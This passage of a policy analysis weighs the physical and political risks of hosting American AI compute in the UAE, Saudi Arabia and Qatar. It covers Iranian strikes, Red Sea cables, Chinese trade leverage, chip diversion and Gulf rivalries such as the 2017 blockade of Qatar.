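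The UAE's mountains are mainly in the north and east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is little more than 100 km from Iranian territory, less than half as far as the Abu Dhabi campus. Rock is good protection, but the power lines, cables and cooling plant outside would be easier for Iran to hit.

The plan's most immediate weakness is that it mainly concerns the later 4 GW. The first gigawatt, which American companies are waiting for, is being built as a single campus at a location Iran knows.

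### The three countries under fire

Most of the wartime figures below come from Cengiz and colleagues and run only to April, so they exclude the renewed fighting since July. The distances are approximate.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones engaged by 9 April | Nearly 1,000 drones by 20 April; no missile total | No total given |
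| Share intercepted | No official percentage | "Majority"; no exact figure | Over 90 percent, according to officials |
| Energy damage | Fire at the Ruwais refinery; three attacks on the Habshan gas plant | Ras Tanura refinery shut briefly; attacks on the East-West oil pipeline | Ras Laffan gas complex shut down; 17 percent of production lost for up to five years |
| Distance from Iran | Abu Dhabi campus, 250 km | Riyadh, 600 km; Neom, 1,200 km | Doha, 260 km |
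| Ports outside the Strait of Hormuz | Fujairah | The whole Red Sea coast | None |
| Land area | 84,000 sq km | 2.15 million sq km | 12,000 sq km |

The UAE faced the most weapons. According to one database cited in the study, it was the target of 35 percent of all Iranian attacks up to 8 April. Its defences performed well, but the study still counts 48 confirmed strikes on important economic and infrastructure sites, about one for every 59 missiles and drones the defences engaged. Amazon lost two facilities to direct hits.

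A high interception rate also protects a single large target less than it seems to. If a host has a 90 percent chance of shooting down each drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 reaches a data centre is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With a 98 percent interception rate, it is still about a third. A few drones that hit critical equipment can stop a cluster for months, so a site that Iran was determined to hit would need near-perfect defences or a lot of spare equipment.

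Qatar probably faced fewer weapons than the UAE but suffered the most serious single loss. Iran attacked Ras Laffan on 2 March, and the operator stopped production. A later attack that month, after Israel hit Iran's South Pars gas field, did the lasting damage by destroying some of the units that purify and chill gas for export. Qatar exports most of its gas, so it could lose 17 percent of production and still have plenty for its own power stations. But some of its largest power and desalination plants are in the same industrial city, so an attack there could cut off a data centre's electricity as well as the state's income.

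Damage in Qatar can also affect the UAE, because a pipeline from Ras Laffan supplies a substantial share of the gas that the UAE burns for power. The UAE also has nuclear and solar plants, so it depends less on any one fuel than Qatar does. But Iran hit Habshan, an important source of the UAE's domestic gas, three times.

The Strait of Hormuz matters less to a running data centre than to an oil exporter. Chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, but transformers, chillers and generators usually come by sea, and every Qatari port is inside the strait. The UAE can land cargo at Fujairah and truck it across the country, although a drone attack hit the oil and port zone there on 16 March. Saudi Arabia can use Jeddah, which became a major logistics hub after Iran largely closed the strait.

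Saudi Arabia has the clear physical advantage. It is large enough to put sites more than 1,000 km apart, and its refinery at Ras Tanura was running again by 13 March. The kingdom's size would do little to protect a data centre near its Gulf coast, since Dhahran is only about 210 km from Iran. Qatar comes last because it is so small. Two data centres at opposite ends of the country would still be within easy range of the same drones and depend on the same few power plants.

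### Whether the Red Sea coast is safer

The main argument for building on the Red Sea coast is its distance from Iran, which also made the Taif air base attractive to American forces. Riyadh is about 600 km from Iran, and Neom, where Humain is building its largest campus, is about twice as far. Fewer of Iran's missiles can reach Neom, and a drone flying there from Iran would have to cross hundreds of kilometres of defended territory, giving the Saudis hours to find it.

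Iran has nevertheless attacked the Red Sea coast, hitting the port of Yanbu in March, when Saudi Arabia was sending oil there to avoid the Strait of Hormuz. Iran can also attack from its allies' territory. Up to half of the drones fired at Saudi Arabia came from Iraq, whose western border is about 600 km from Neom, half as far as Iran is.

The Houthis in Yemen are the larger worry. In March they were holding back from attacking Saudi Arabia, which made the western coast look safer than it was. In November the Saudi-led coalition reported destroying a Houthi cruise missile. *Middle East war* (Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was heading for the south of the kingdom, though an earlier report had it flying towards Riyadh. Neither place is near Neom, which is about 1,400 km from Houthi territory. But the Houthis have repeatedly fired on Eilat, an Israeli port farther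 north than Neom, and one of their drones wounded about 20 people there in September 2025.

The cables are a separate problem, because most of the data capacity between Europe and Asia runs through the Red Sea. In early 2024 the Houthis hit a cargo ship, which drifted with its anchor down and probably cut three cables. In September 2025 two more cable systems failed near Jeddah, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of slower connections. Iranian state media now present cables as something Iran could threaten deliberately. PressTV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) listed cables alongside data centres and AI facilities as at risk if the United States attacked again.

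Neom's location helps because its traffic to Europe can go north through Egypt or overland, without passing Yemen. Traffic to Asia would have to pass Yemen or cross the peninsula to the Gulf, where the cables are exposed to Iran. If those routes were cut, a cluster training models could keep running on the northern links alone, but one serving customers in India would be disrupted more.

The claim that the Red Sea coast is safer therefore holds for attacks from Iran itself but is much weaker for attacks by Iran's allies. On present evidence, a site at Neom would still be safer than one in Abu Dhabi or Doha, because its attackers would have fewer suitable weapons and would have to send them farther. That could change quickly if the Houthis resumed full-scale war with Saudi Arabia.

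### One campus or five sites

Dispersal is the main idea in the Emirati redesign, because it limits how much computing is lost when an attack stops one site. For example, if an owner has 1 GW of chips on a single campus and an attack stops it for 30 days, the owner loses all 30 gigawatt-days of computing. If the same chips are spread equally over five sites of 200 MW each, stopping one site for 30 days removes 6 gigawatt-days, and the owner keeps 80 percent of its computing for the month.

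Epoch AI projects that the full Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100 equivalents. At that size, the single campus would lose 60 million chip-days and the dispersed cluster would lose 12 million. If the outage lasted 270 days, which is closer to Amazon's experience, the single campus would lose 270 gigawatt-days and the dispersed cluster would lose 54.

This assumes that the attacker hits only one site under either plan, but five sites give the attacker five chances. If each site has a 10 percent chance of losing 30 days of computing, the average loss is 3 gigawatt-days under both plans. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, using five sites raises the chance of losing something from 10 percent to 41 percent and lowers the chance of losing everything from 10 percent to 1 in 100,000. A company in a close race would probably accept that trade, because it could survive a slower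 month more easily than a month with no computing.

Dispersal has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. The host needs air defences at five places, and the owner needs five sets of staff and spare parts. Training one model across all five also requires very fast links between them. If a strike on one site halted the whole run for a day while engineers restarted it on the other four, the loss would rise from 6 to 6.8 gigawatt-days, still far below 30.

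The assumption that the sites would fail independently is more doubtful. Iran fired enough at the UAE in six weeks to attack five sites many times over, and if they all relied on the same gas plant, it could shut them down by hitting the plant instead. Having five Emirati sites would protect an owner much better against a single lucky drone than against a campaign to cut the country's power supply. To guard against such a campaign, the owner would have to put some of its chips on another country's grid.

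## How much pressure China could bring

Iran tried to stop American computing in the Gulf by firing at it, but China would more likely put pressure on the host government, threatening to cut trade, investment or technology unless the host restricted an American company's work. There is no public sign that Beijing has made such a demand about a data centre, so any forecast has to be based on what each side would lose.

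China is the largest trading partner of all three states. How much pressure it could bring through that trade depends on which side would be harmed less if the trade stopped, and the volume of trade does not measure this.

### When trade becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Eichengreen (2026) summarises the book, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. The partners know this and may give way before it threatens them.

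A Chinese threat would put pressure on a host only if the host stood to lose a lot, could not soon replace what it lost, and would lose more than China. Suppose a host sells China $20 billion of oil a year and China stops buying. If the host can sell the same oil elsewhere at a 5 percent discount, it loses $1 billion a year, and China has to find another supplier.

David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have tried to measure this kind of power by comparing how much each country in a pair depends on the other's goods, giving more weight to goods that are hard to buy elsewhere. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economic size would suggest. Because they measure dependence on imports, their work suggests looking at the machinery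 the Gulf buys from China before the oil and gas it sells there.

Chinese pressure has had mixed results elsewhere. When South Korea accepted an American THAAD missile-defence battery in 2016, China stopped group tours and shut most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. It kept buying Korean memory chips, which its factories needed. Seoul kept the battery but said in 2017 that it was not considering additional batteries. In 2020 China restricted Australian coal, barley and wine but spared iron ore, again because it had no good substitute. Many affected exporters found other buyers, and China later lifted most of the restrictions.

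Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, faulted his own theory for treating dependence as fixed, when the weaker country usually pays more attention to the relationship than the stronger one does and works harder to loosen it.

### What the three states buy and sell

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of exports | 10.3 percent in 2023 | 14.6 percent in 2025; 8.0 percent in August 2026 | 18.4 percent in 2025 |
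| China's share of imports | Largest supplier of non-oil goods | 27.5 percent in 2025; 21.9 percent in August 2026 | 17.2 percent in 2025 |
| Main sales to China | Oil | Oil and other fuels, 83 percent of the total in 2025 | Gas and other fuels, 95 percent of the total in 2024 |
| Chinese direct investment | $6.3 billion, reported in 2024 | About $3.4 billion at the end of 2025 | Stakes in gas projects; no total |
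| Long commitments | 35-year port lease from 2018 | 20-year oil supply deal from 2023 | 27-year gas contracts |

Saudi Arabia's two-way trade with China was about $115 billion in 2025, with exports of 170.4 billion riyals ($45 billion) and imports of 261.2 billion riyals ($70 billion), according to the Saudi economy ministry's figures in DataSaudi's *People's Republic of China*. Arab News' *Saudi non-oil exports jump 18.9% to $97bn in 2025* puts China's share of exports at 14.6 percent, ahead of the UAE and India. GASTAT's *Non-oil exports rise by 7.4% in December 2025* shows that Japan bought more from the kingdom than China did that month. This fits the idea that Saudi oil has many possible buyers.

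The war has provided a rough test of how well Saudi Arabia could withstand losing exports to China. In August 2026 it sold China goods worth 7.0 billion riyals, about half the monthly average for 2025. Sales to the rest of the world barely changed, and total exports fell by about a tenth. High oil prices probably softened the loss, and one month is a small sample, but Saudi Arabia has evidently coped with losing half of its sales to China.

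Saudi Arabia's imports are a more serious weakness. China supplied 27.5 percent of them in 2025 and the United States 8.2 percent, according to *Aràbia Saudita*, a country profile by the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ. A third of the Chinese goods were electrical machinery and equipment, a category that includes the transformers and batteries a data centre needs. Other countries make these too, but buyers often wait two years or more for large transformers.

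Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, owns 10 percent of Rongsheng, a Chinese refiner, and agreed in 2023 to supply it with 480,000 barrels of oil a day for 20 years. The deal guarantees Aramco a customer, but it also puts a Saudi asset where Beijing could target it.

Arab League members supplied more than 40 percent of China's crude oil imports in the first seven months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Trade between China, Arab League members hits record high* (2025). Beijing could therefore hardly boycott the whole Gulf, but it could punish one state and buy more from the others.

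### The UAE's re-exports

Non-oil trade between the UAE and China reached $111.5 billion in 2025, according to Ibrahim, a reporter for the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. That is nearly three times the $39 billion of trade with the United States reported in the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* (2026). Much of the trade with China is in Chinese goods, such as phones and machinery, that traders import through Dubai or Abu Dhabi and then send on to Africa and the rest of the Middle East.

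The UAE's non-oil trade was 3.8 trillion dirhams in 2025, including 830.2 billion in re-exports, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026). Re-exported goods, such as phones, are counted twice in the total, as imports and again as re-exports, so transit trade accounts for roughly 44 percent of it.

The proportion is probably higher for China. Ibrahim writes that about 60 percent of Chinese trade goes on from Emirati ports to other places. The wording is loose, but if the figure applies to the bilateral total, about $67 billion of the $111.5 billion was passing through and only $45 billion involved the UAE's own economy. The UAE earns port fees and traders' margins on the transit goods. If these came to 10 percent of the goods' value, losing all the transit trade would cost the UAE about $7 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of its GDP. China would lose its main distribution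 centre for the region, and its exporters would need time to set up another.

China matters less to the UAE as a customer than as a supplier. It ranks first as a source of imports but only eleventh as a buyer of non-oil exports, according to Aletihad. With oil included, China took 10.3 percent of Emirati goods exports in 2023, second to India, according to the Australian foreign ministry's fact sheet *United Arab Emirates*.

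China accounted for 180.7 billion dirhams, or 9 percent, of the UAE's 1.937 trillion in non-oil trade in the first half of 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid*. But gold made up 706.2 billion of total trade and all of its growth over the previous year. Excluding gold, China's share could be as high as 15 percent. Trade with China was running about 12 percent below its average 2025 pace, perhaps because the UAE's largest container ports are inside the Strait of Hormuz.

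Chinese companies have assets in the UAE that Beijing would not want to endanger. COSCO, a Chinese state shipping group, has a 35-year lease on a terminal at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has issued more than 14,000 licences to Chinese businesses. In a trade war, the UAE could retaliate against some of these businesses.

### Qatar's gas contracts

Qatar's trade with China is much smaller, at $23.8 billion in 2025, according to The Peninsula's *China, Qatar look to next ‘Golden Decade’ as bilateral trade reaches $23.8bn* (2026). But China is Qatar's largest customer, buying 18.4 percent of its exports, and its largest supplier, as DFAT's *Qatar* shows. Trading Economics' *Qatar Exports to China* lists $17.95 billion of the $18.9 billion in Qatari exports to China in 2024 as fuels.

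Most of that is liquefied natural gas (LNG), which producers chill so it can travel by ship. In 2023 the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) agreed to buy 4 million tonnes a year for 27 years. It also took a 5 percent stake in one production unit of Qatar's North Field East expansion, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Unpacking the Recent China-Qatar LNG Deals*. Sinopec, another Chinese state company, signed for the same amount and period, and later signed a second 27-year contract, according to LNG Prime's *QatarEnergy inks 27-year LNG supply deal with China’s Sinopec*.

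These long contracts bind both sides. LNG contracts usually oblige the buyer to pay for most of the agreed amount even if it refuses delivery, and a Chinese company that walked away could face arbitration. It would also hurt a project it partly owned. At $10 per million British thermal units, the 8 million tonnes a year in the first CNPC and Sinopec contracts would be worth about $4 billion annually, or 2 percent of Qatar's GDP. Qatar would lose that much only if it could not sell any of the gas elsewhere.

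That could become harder when the expansion is finished, since Qatar plans to raise its capacity from 77 million to 126 million tonnes a year and will need many more customers. For now, it is exporting too little to supply the customers it has. Qatar had exported only 18 LNG cargoes by the end of August, against 509 in the same period of 2025, according to MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026).

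A Chinese boycott would do little to Qatar, which can't ship its gas anyway and has survived a far larger loss of sales than China alone could cause. China might now have more influence by offering help than by making threats. It was Iran's main oil customer before the war and could promise to press Tehran to let Qatari tankers through the strait. No one knows whether Iran would agree, but even a fair chance of that would be very valuable to Qatar.

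Qatar is also adding commercial ties to the United States. In October it agreed to buy up to 7 million tonnes of American LNG a year from Woodside and Cheniere, to sell when the Strait of Hormuz is closed (MarineLink's *QatarEnergy Purchases Long-Term LNG Supplies In Case of Future Hormuz Disruptions* (2026)). That is nearly as much as Qatar committed to China in their first two 27-year contracts, though Cheniere's deliveries don't start until 2031.

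### Chinese technology and the promises to Washington

For an AI company, the host's technology suppliers may matter more than its oil customers. A Chinese firm that maintains part of the host's telephone network could spy on traffic or refuse to make repairs in a crisis. If the host had a Chinese source of AI chips, it would have less to fear from losing American ones.

All three states have bought network equipment from Huawei. Alibaba Cloud has had a data centre in Dubai since 2016 and opened a second in October 2025. Saudi Arabia has more ties to Chinese technology companies. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, Alibaba runs a cloud business there with the Saudi telephone company stc, and Aramco announced in 2025 that it was running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre. Qatar's large foreign cloud centres belong to Microsoft and Google.

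G42 has gone furthest in giving up Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company had to choose because "we cannot work with both sides". Besides removing its Huawei equipment, it said in early 2024 that it had sold its investments in China, including shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to press reports at the time, those holdings passed to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The sale therefore reduced G42's ties to China more than those of Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42.

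The UAE government later made a broader promise, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, The Straits Times reported. The terms are not public, but the promise evidently has limits, since Alibaba opened its second Dubai centre five months after the UAE and the United States announced their AI deal. It may cover state-backed AI projects but not ordinary cloud services.

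Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has similarly promised that the company will not buy Huawei equipment. Another Saudi state company, the electronics manufacturer Alat, said in 2024 that it would give up its Chinese partnerships if Washington asked. Neither promise binds Aramco or stc, so an American company in Saudi Arabia could rent from a landlord that uses no Chinese equipment and still depend on networks that contain it.

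Less is known about what Qatar has promised. The American chip terms published in November cover access and customers. Adly (2026) reports in *Qatar, China enter new phase of co-operation across sectors* that Cao Xiaolin, China's ambassador in Doha, named AI as an area for joint work after the Qatari prime minister visited China in September. An ambassador's speech at a national-day reception is weak evidence of a real project, but Qatar has no reason to correct him.

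### Chip diversion

Diversion happens when chips sold legally to one buyer end up serving a user that US rules exclude, usually one in China. Someone can smuggle the chips out, or the buyer can leave them in place and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet.

In January 2025 Reuters, citing a source, reported that investigators had tracked organised smuggling of AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The report did not name G42 or any other large Emirati company. A year earlier, the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 over its alleged links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry.

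US prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The charges came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and they show that his general claim does not hold. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, gave a better answer about the Gulf, saying that modern AI servers come in racks eight feet tall that weigh about two tons, so an inspector can count them. The 35,000 chips approved for Humain would fill fewer than 500 racks of 72. An inspector could count those racks in a day, but the count would not show who was using the chips remotely.

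The Commerce Department takes the risk seriously but doesn't treat it as a reason to withhold chips. In its July Federal Register rule for the UAE, it called the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and wrote that its officer there works with the authorities to keep "illicit procurement networks" from exploiting the UAE's new status and its transport links. The UAE's ports and free zones make it useful to China and a good place to hide a shipment.

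If others divert chips to China, an American company that runs its own cluster in the Gulf can be harmed indirectly, through Washington's reaction. If investigators traced a few thousand smuggled chips to a warehouse in Dubai, the Commerce Department could suspend shipments to the whole of the UAE, and even a company that had done nothing wrong would have to wait for spare parts. China's presence can therefore prevent an owner from expanding even if Beijing never asks the host for anything.

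### If Beijing demanded a shutdown

If Beijing told all three hosts to stop all American AI work on their territory or lose their trade with China, they would also have to consider how Washington would react if they complied. All three peg their currencies to the dollar, keep much of their national savings in American assets and rely on American weapons.

The UAE would almost certainly refuse China's demand. Chinese shipping lines might then avoid its ports, and Chinese refiners might stop buying its oil. On the assumptions above, losing the transit trade would cost about $7 billion a year, and the oil would go mostly to other Asian buyers. Complying would end the $30 billion Stargate UAE project and the country's licence-free access to chips. G42's own permission is due to lapse in April 2027, so Washington could punish the UAE just by not renewing it. Losing even 1 percent of the UAE's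 $1 trillion of American investments would cost more than losing a year of Chinese transit trade, and the UAE would still need American interceptors.

Saudi Arabia would have a harder choice. Selling its Chinese oil elsewhere at a 5 percent discount would cost about $2 billion a year. Replacing $70 billion of Chinese imports at prices 15 percent higher would cost about $10 billion more, and shortages would delay construction across the kingdom. It also has fewer American chips to lose than the UAE. But it could not replace American weapons and parts, which it needs against Iran and the Houthis. Humain is also counting on American chips for its plan to reach 6 GW by 2034. Beijing could offer Huawei's instead, but a US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, nearly all for China. Output has presumably grown since, but China would have to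 divert chips from its own companies to fill any large Saudi order. Saudi Arabia would probably refuse too, though more politely and perhaps with some concession to China.

Qatar would risk little gas revenue by refusing China's demands while the Strait of Hormuz is closed. If it complied, it could lose the American base at Al Udeid, Trump's promise of defence and its new allowance of 300,000 chips. American companies, including ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, are also partners in its gas expansion. As a small state that depends heavily on American protection, Qatar has the least room of the three to defy Washington for China's sake. That would change if Beijing could reopen the strait to Qatari ships, because Qatar would then have to weigh its main source of income against its main protector.

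Beijing would be more likely to win a smaller concession from a host, such as delaying a permit for new data halls, keeping military work off a cluster or leaving a Chinese contractor in place on a nearby network. None of these would obviously break a promise to Washington, and the American company might never learn why its permit was late. South Korea made a similar concession in 2017, when it kept the American THAAD missile defense system it had but agreed not to add to it.

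During an AI takeoff, China might accept losses that would deter it now, and so might a host. Washington would probably make stronger threats too. The host would face much more pressure from both countries, but Washington could do it more immediate harm because it supplies the host's interceptors.

### Whether hedging makes a host safer

Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on one. Critics of Gulf hosting see it as a warning sign, because a government that deals with both sides has Chinese investors to please and Chinese equipment in its networks. They think such a government may be willing to trade away an American cluster if Beijing makes a good offer. On this view, the safest host would have almost no Chinese ties.

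The opposing argument is that giving in to Chinese pressure would undermine the UAE's hedging between the two powers. Dubai's traders and Abu Dhabi's ports do business with everyone because both America and China expect the UAE to keep its contracts. If it shut down an American data centre at China's request, Chinese companies would learn that it might do the same to them at America's request. The UAE would also be left depending on one great power, which hedging is meant to prevent.

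The second argument is much more convincing about seizure than about an owner's freedom to use its chips. None of the three governments would gain enough from China to make up for losing the United States, and a host that wants to keep both has good reason to leave the owner's property alone. But in a US-China conflict, a host trying to stay on good terms with both sides might think it fair to everyone to ask an American company to pause its most sensitive work. The company would still own its chips but could not use them for that work when it most needed to.

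Hedging also differs by sector. The UAE has kept Chinese ports, traders and solar panels but removed Chinese suppliers from its main AI company. It therefore has little Chinese AI technology to fall back on if American shipments stop, which makes the American threat to withhold chips more effective. Saudi Arabia has made a narrower break with Chinese suppliers, at Humain, while other state companies still work with Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For an owner choosing between the two countries, how much each trades with China matters less than who supplies the network outside the owner's data centre and whether the host could run its AI plans without American chips.

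## How rivalries in the region could reach a data centre

A neighbour on bad terms with the host country could stop an American cluster in the Gulf by closing a border that the cluster's parts have to cross, whereas China would need the host government's help. No Gulf state is known to have targeted another's AI compute in a dispute, so the evidence comes from disputes over other matters, mainly the blockade of Qatar from 2017 to 2021 and the recent rift between Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

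### Four ways a quarrel could do harm

A closed border or airspace stops parts and people from reaching a data centre. The harm builds slowly, because a cluster can run for months on what is already on site. If 6 percent of the chips failed each year and none were replaced, a cluster of 200,000 would lose 1,000 a month and still have 188,000 after a year. A missing pump or transformer could stop a whole hall, so an owner would want plenty of spares in the country. Being unable to expand would hurt more, because world capacity is growing so fast that a cluster would lose about 70 percent of its share of it by staying the same size for a year.

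A state can also obstruct submarine cables, because companies need its permission to land them or to repair them in its territorial waters. After the Red Sea cable cuts of early 2024, Yemen's government reportedly let crews repair two of the three cables but delayed work on the third over its owners' dealings with a Houthi-controlled telephone company. Saudi Arabia has most of the Red Sea's eastern shore, so it could delay repairs to cables that carry Emirati traffic to Europe.

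Some Gulf states arm groups in other countries, and such a group could attack a rival's data centre while its sponsor denied responsibility. Iran's allies have attacked Saudi Arabia in this way, but no group backed by one of the three hosts is known to have attacked another's territory. A covert cyberattack by one host on another is more plausible. In May 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency. The Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed the UAE was behind the hack, but the UAE denied involvement.

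A rival could also lobby Washington, which decides who gets chips. Steptoe, an American law firm, notes that in January 2026 Saudi Arabia reportedly pressed the Trump administration to sanction the UAE over the war in Sudan. The attempt failed, and nobody has reported a similar request about chips. But sanctions on an Emirati company that buys chips could have cut off its supply, and the Commerce Department could withdraw the UAE's licence-free access without notice.

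### The blockade of Qatar

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and began a blockade, accusing it of supporting terrorism. They later issued 13 demands, including that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base and reduce its ties with Iran. Qatar denied the accusation and accepted none of the demands. The blockade lasted 43 months, until a Gulf summit in January 2021.

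| Route | What the blockaders did | How Qatar coped | The same step in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land crossing | Brought in goods by air and sea, many from Turkey and Iran | Qatar would lose a road that matters more while the Strait of Hormuz is largely closed |
| Air | Closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft | Flew over Iran | Flights would depend on a country at war with the United States |
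| Sea | Barred Qatari ships from their ports | Sent cargo through Oman | Ships from Oman would have to pass the strait |
| Money | The Saudi central bank advised banks not to deal with Qatari banks in Qatari riyals | Used state savings to support its banks | An American owner could still pay in dollars |
| People | Ordered their own citizens home and Qataris out | Relied on workers from other countries | American staff could stay but would have few flights |

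Qatar could afford to adapt. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that it spent close to $40 billion supporting its economy in the first two months. Qatar also kept exporting gas, even to the UAE, through a pipeline that supplies Emirati power stations. Cutting off that gas was the obvious way to retaliate, but Qatar chose not to. This is mildly reassuring for operators of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which could lose electricity if the two countries quarrel again.

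Hosting the American air base at Al Udeid did not win Qatar President Trump's support when the blockade began. The next day, he suggested on Twitter that the blockade was a result of his recent visit to Riyadh. On 9 June he called Qatar "a funder of terrorism at a very high level", although his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had asked the blockading countries that day to ease the measures. Five days later his defence secretary signed a $12 billion sale of F-15 fighters to Qatar. The Pentagon said flights from Al Udeid continued but that the dispute was making longer-term planning harder. In April 2018 Trump welcomed the emir to the White House.

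The two sides also competed for influence in Washington. According to press reports, a leading fundraiser for Trump pushed anti-Qatar policies while expecting large consulting contracts from Saudi Arabia and the UAE. An unnamed source later alleged that the two countries had planned to invade Qatar but dropped the idea because the United States objected. If that is true, American support protected Qatar from an invasion, though it took much longer to help reopen the border.

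When Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, and Saudi Arabia closed the land border, an American company with a cluster in Doha would have found the US, Qatar's largest military partner, divided over whose side to take. Trump's 2025 order promising to defend Qatar would probably not prevent the same division today, because it covers armed attacks, and a border closure is not clearly an armed attack.

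### What the same blockade would do to a cluster today

Qatar got through the 2017 blockade largely by flying over Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Neither route is dependable now, and Saudi roads have become the main substitute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Bypasses ‘Hormuz’ Disruption with Transcontinental Network* describes the kingdom as a land corridor for Gulf trade, with more than 500,000 trucks and rail capacity for over 2,500 containers a day. Closing the Saudi border again would therefore hurt Qatar more than it did in 2017, even if no other state joined in.

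If Qatar's neighbours blockaded it again, as they did in 2017, a finished cluster would probably keep running, since Qatar generates power from its own gas and desalinates its own water. The owner would have trouble rotating staff and would slowly run out of parts. The US Air Force could fly chips and small parts to Al Udeid if the president wanted it to, but President Trump might not have wanted that in June 2017, when he publicly supported the blockade.

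If Saudi Arabia closed its land crossing with Qatar, the closure would disrupt a half-built cluster much more than a finished one, because most of the heavy equipment still needed could not come by air. Nearly all the AI compute planned for Qatar is half-built or at an earlier stage. A closure in 2027 might leave an American operator with chips approved for export but no building to put them in.

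Another blockade of Qatar is unlikely. The blockading states got none of what they demanded, and Qatar became more self-sufficient and closer to Turkey and Iran. Saudi Arabia would also have to start a second confrontation while the Houthis were firing on it.

### The Saudi-Emirati rift

Saudi Arabia and the UAE enforced the blockade together, and two years earlier they had gone to war as allies against the Houthis in Yemen. They drifted apart there because they backed different Yemeni forces. In December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist group backed by the UAE, seized the eastern provinces of Hadramout and Mahra. AGSI's *A Saudi-UAE Thaw?* (2026) describes this as crossing a Saudi red line on border security. On 30 December the Saudi-led coalition bombed a shipment at the Yemeni port of Mukalla that it said contained Emirati weapons for the separatists. The UAE denied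 directing the separatists' offensive and said the vehicles in the shipment were for its own forces.

Yemen's government had retaken the south by 10 January. Later that month, the Saudi foreign minister said good relations depended on the UAE withdrawing completely from Yemen, and the UAE said it had done so, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi Arabia wants 'strong, positive' relationship with UAE after Yemen row* (2026).

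Saudi Arabia supports the army in Sudan's civil war. Many governments and researchers have accused the UAE of arming the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. The UAE denies this. Sudan gives Saudi lobbyists a better argument against the UAE in Washington than Yemen does, because members of Congress have already tried to block arms sales to the UAE over Sudan's war.

On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced that it was leaving OPEC after 59 years as a member. Saudi Arabia in effect leads the oil exporters' group. The UAE's energy minister presented the exit as purely an economic policy decision, according to *Wither the GCC?* from the Middle East Institute, NUS, in Singapore. Steptoe agrees that the UAE wanted to sell more oil while demand lasts, but also reads the exit as a rebuke to Saudi production policy. Both motives are plausible. The UAE announced its exit on a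 day when Gulf officials were meeting in Saudi Arabia to discuss the war, and left within days, so it evidently did little to make the exit easier for Saudi Arabia to accept.

Analysts disagree about how serious the rift between Saudi Arabia and the UAE was. Middle East Eye pointed out that even at the worst of the blockade, Saudi Arabia never bombed forces aligned with Qatar. AGSI's *Saudi Arabia and the UAE Publicly Reconcile* finds it more telling that the two states never broke off relations, as both had done with Qatar, and concludes that the tensions were manageable. AGSI's test is more useful to the owner of a data centre, because bombing in Mukalla does not interrupt work in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, whereas a break like the one in 2017 would close roads and airspace.

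### Payments, trucks and the contest over AI

The rift did affect business, in milder ways. From about May, companies found that transfers from Saudi accounts to the UAE were being delayed or returned. Saudi Arabia had quietly ordered extra oversight of such payments, according to three people with direct knowledge cited in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Six businesspeople said Saudi banks had given them no official explanation. Some firms sent money through third countries instead, and some individuals carried cash between the two states, Semafor reported.

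Shipments of goods slowed too. Semafor's *Saudi-UAE border trade slows amid tensions* (2026) describes trucks from the UAE waiting at the Saudi border, some for more than a week. Saudi Arabia announced no change of policy, and the crossing has often been a bottleneck, so not every delay was political. But Saudi Arabia had also held up Emirati trade in 2021, during a dispute over oil production and company headquarters.

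These delays would have hurt an American project in Saudi Arabia more than one in the UAE. Many suppliers keep their regional stock in Dubai, so Saudi customs could hold up a cooling part on its way to a contractor in Riyadh. A full border closure would hurt the UAE more, because it now relies on deliveries from the Saudi side. In the first 25 days of March, 41,229 trucks left for the UAE through the Al-Bat'ha crossing, or about 1,650 a day, according to Arab News' *Saudi land ports record 88k truck movements to GCC in 25 days* (2026).

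A Saudi border closure would make building in Abu Dhabi slower and more expensive, but it could not cut the UAE off, because the country has ports outside the Strait of Hormuz and a land border with Oman. Trade through Dubai's Hatta crossing on that border nearly tripled to $10 billion in the first half of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai's Hatta crossing trade value triples to $10bn in H1* (2026).

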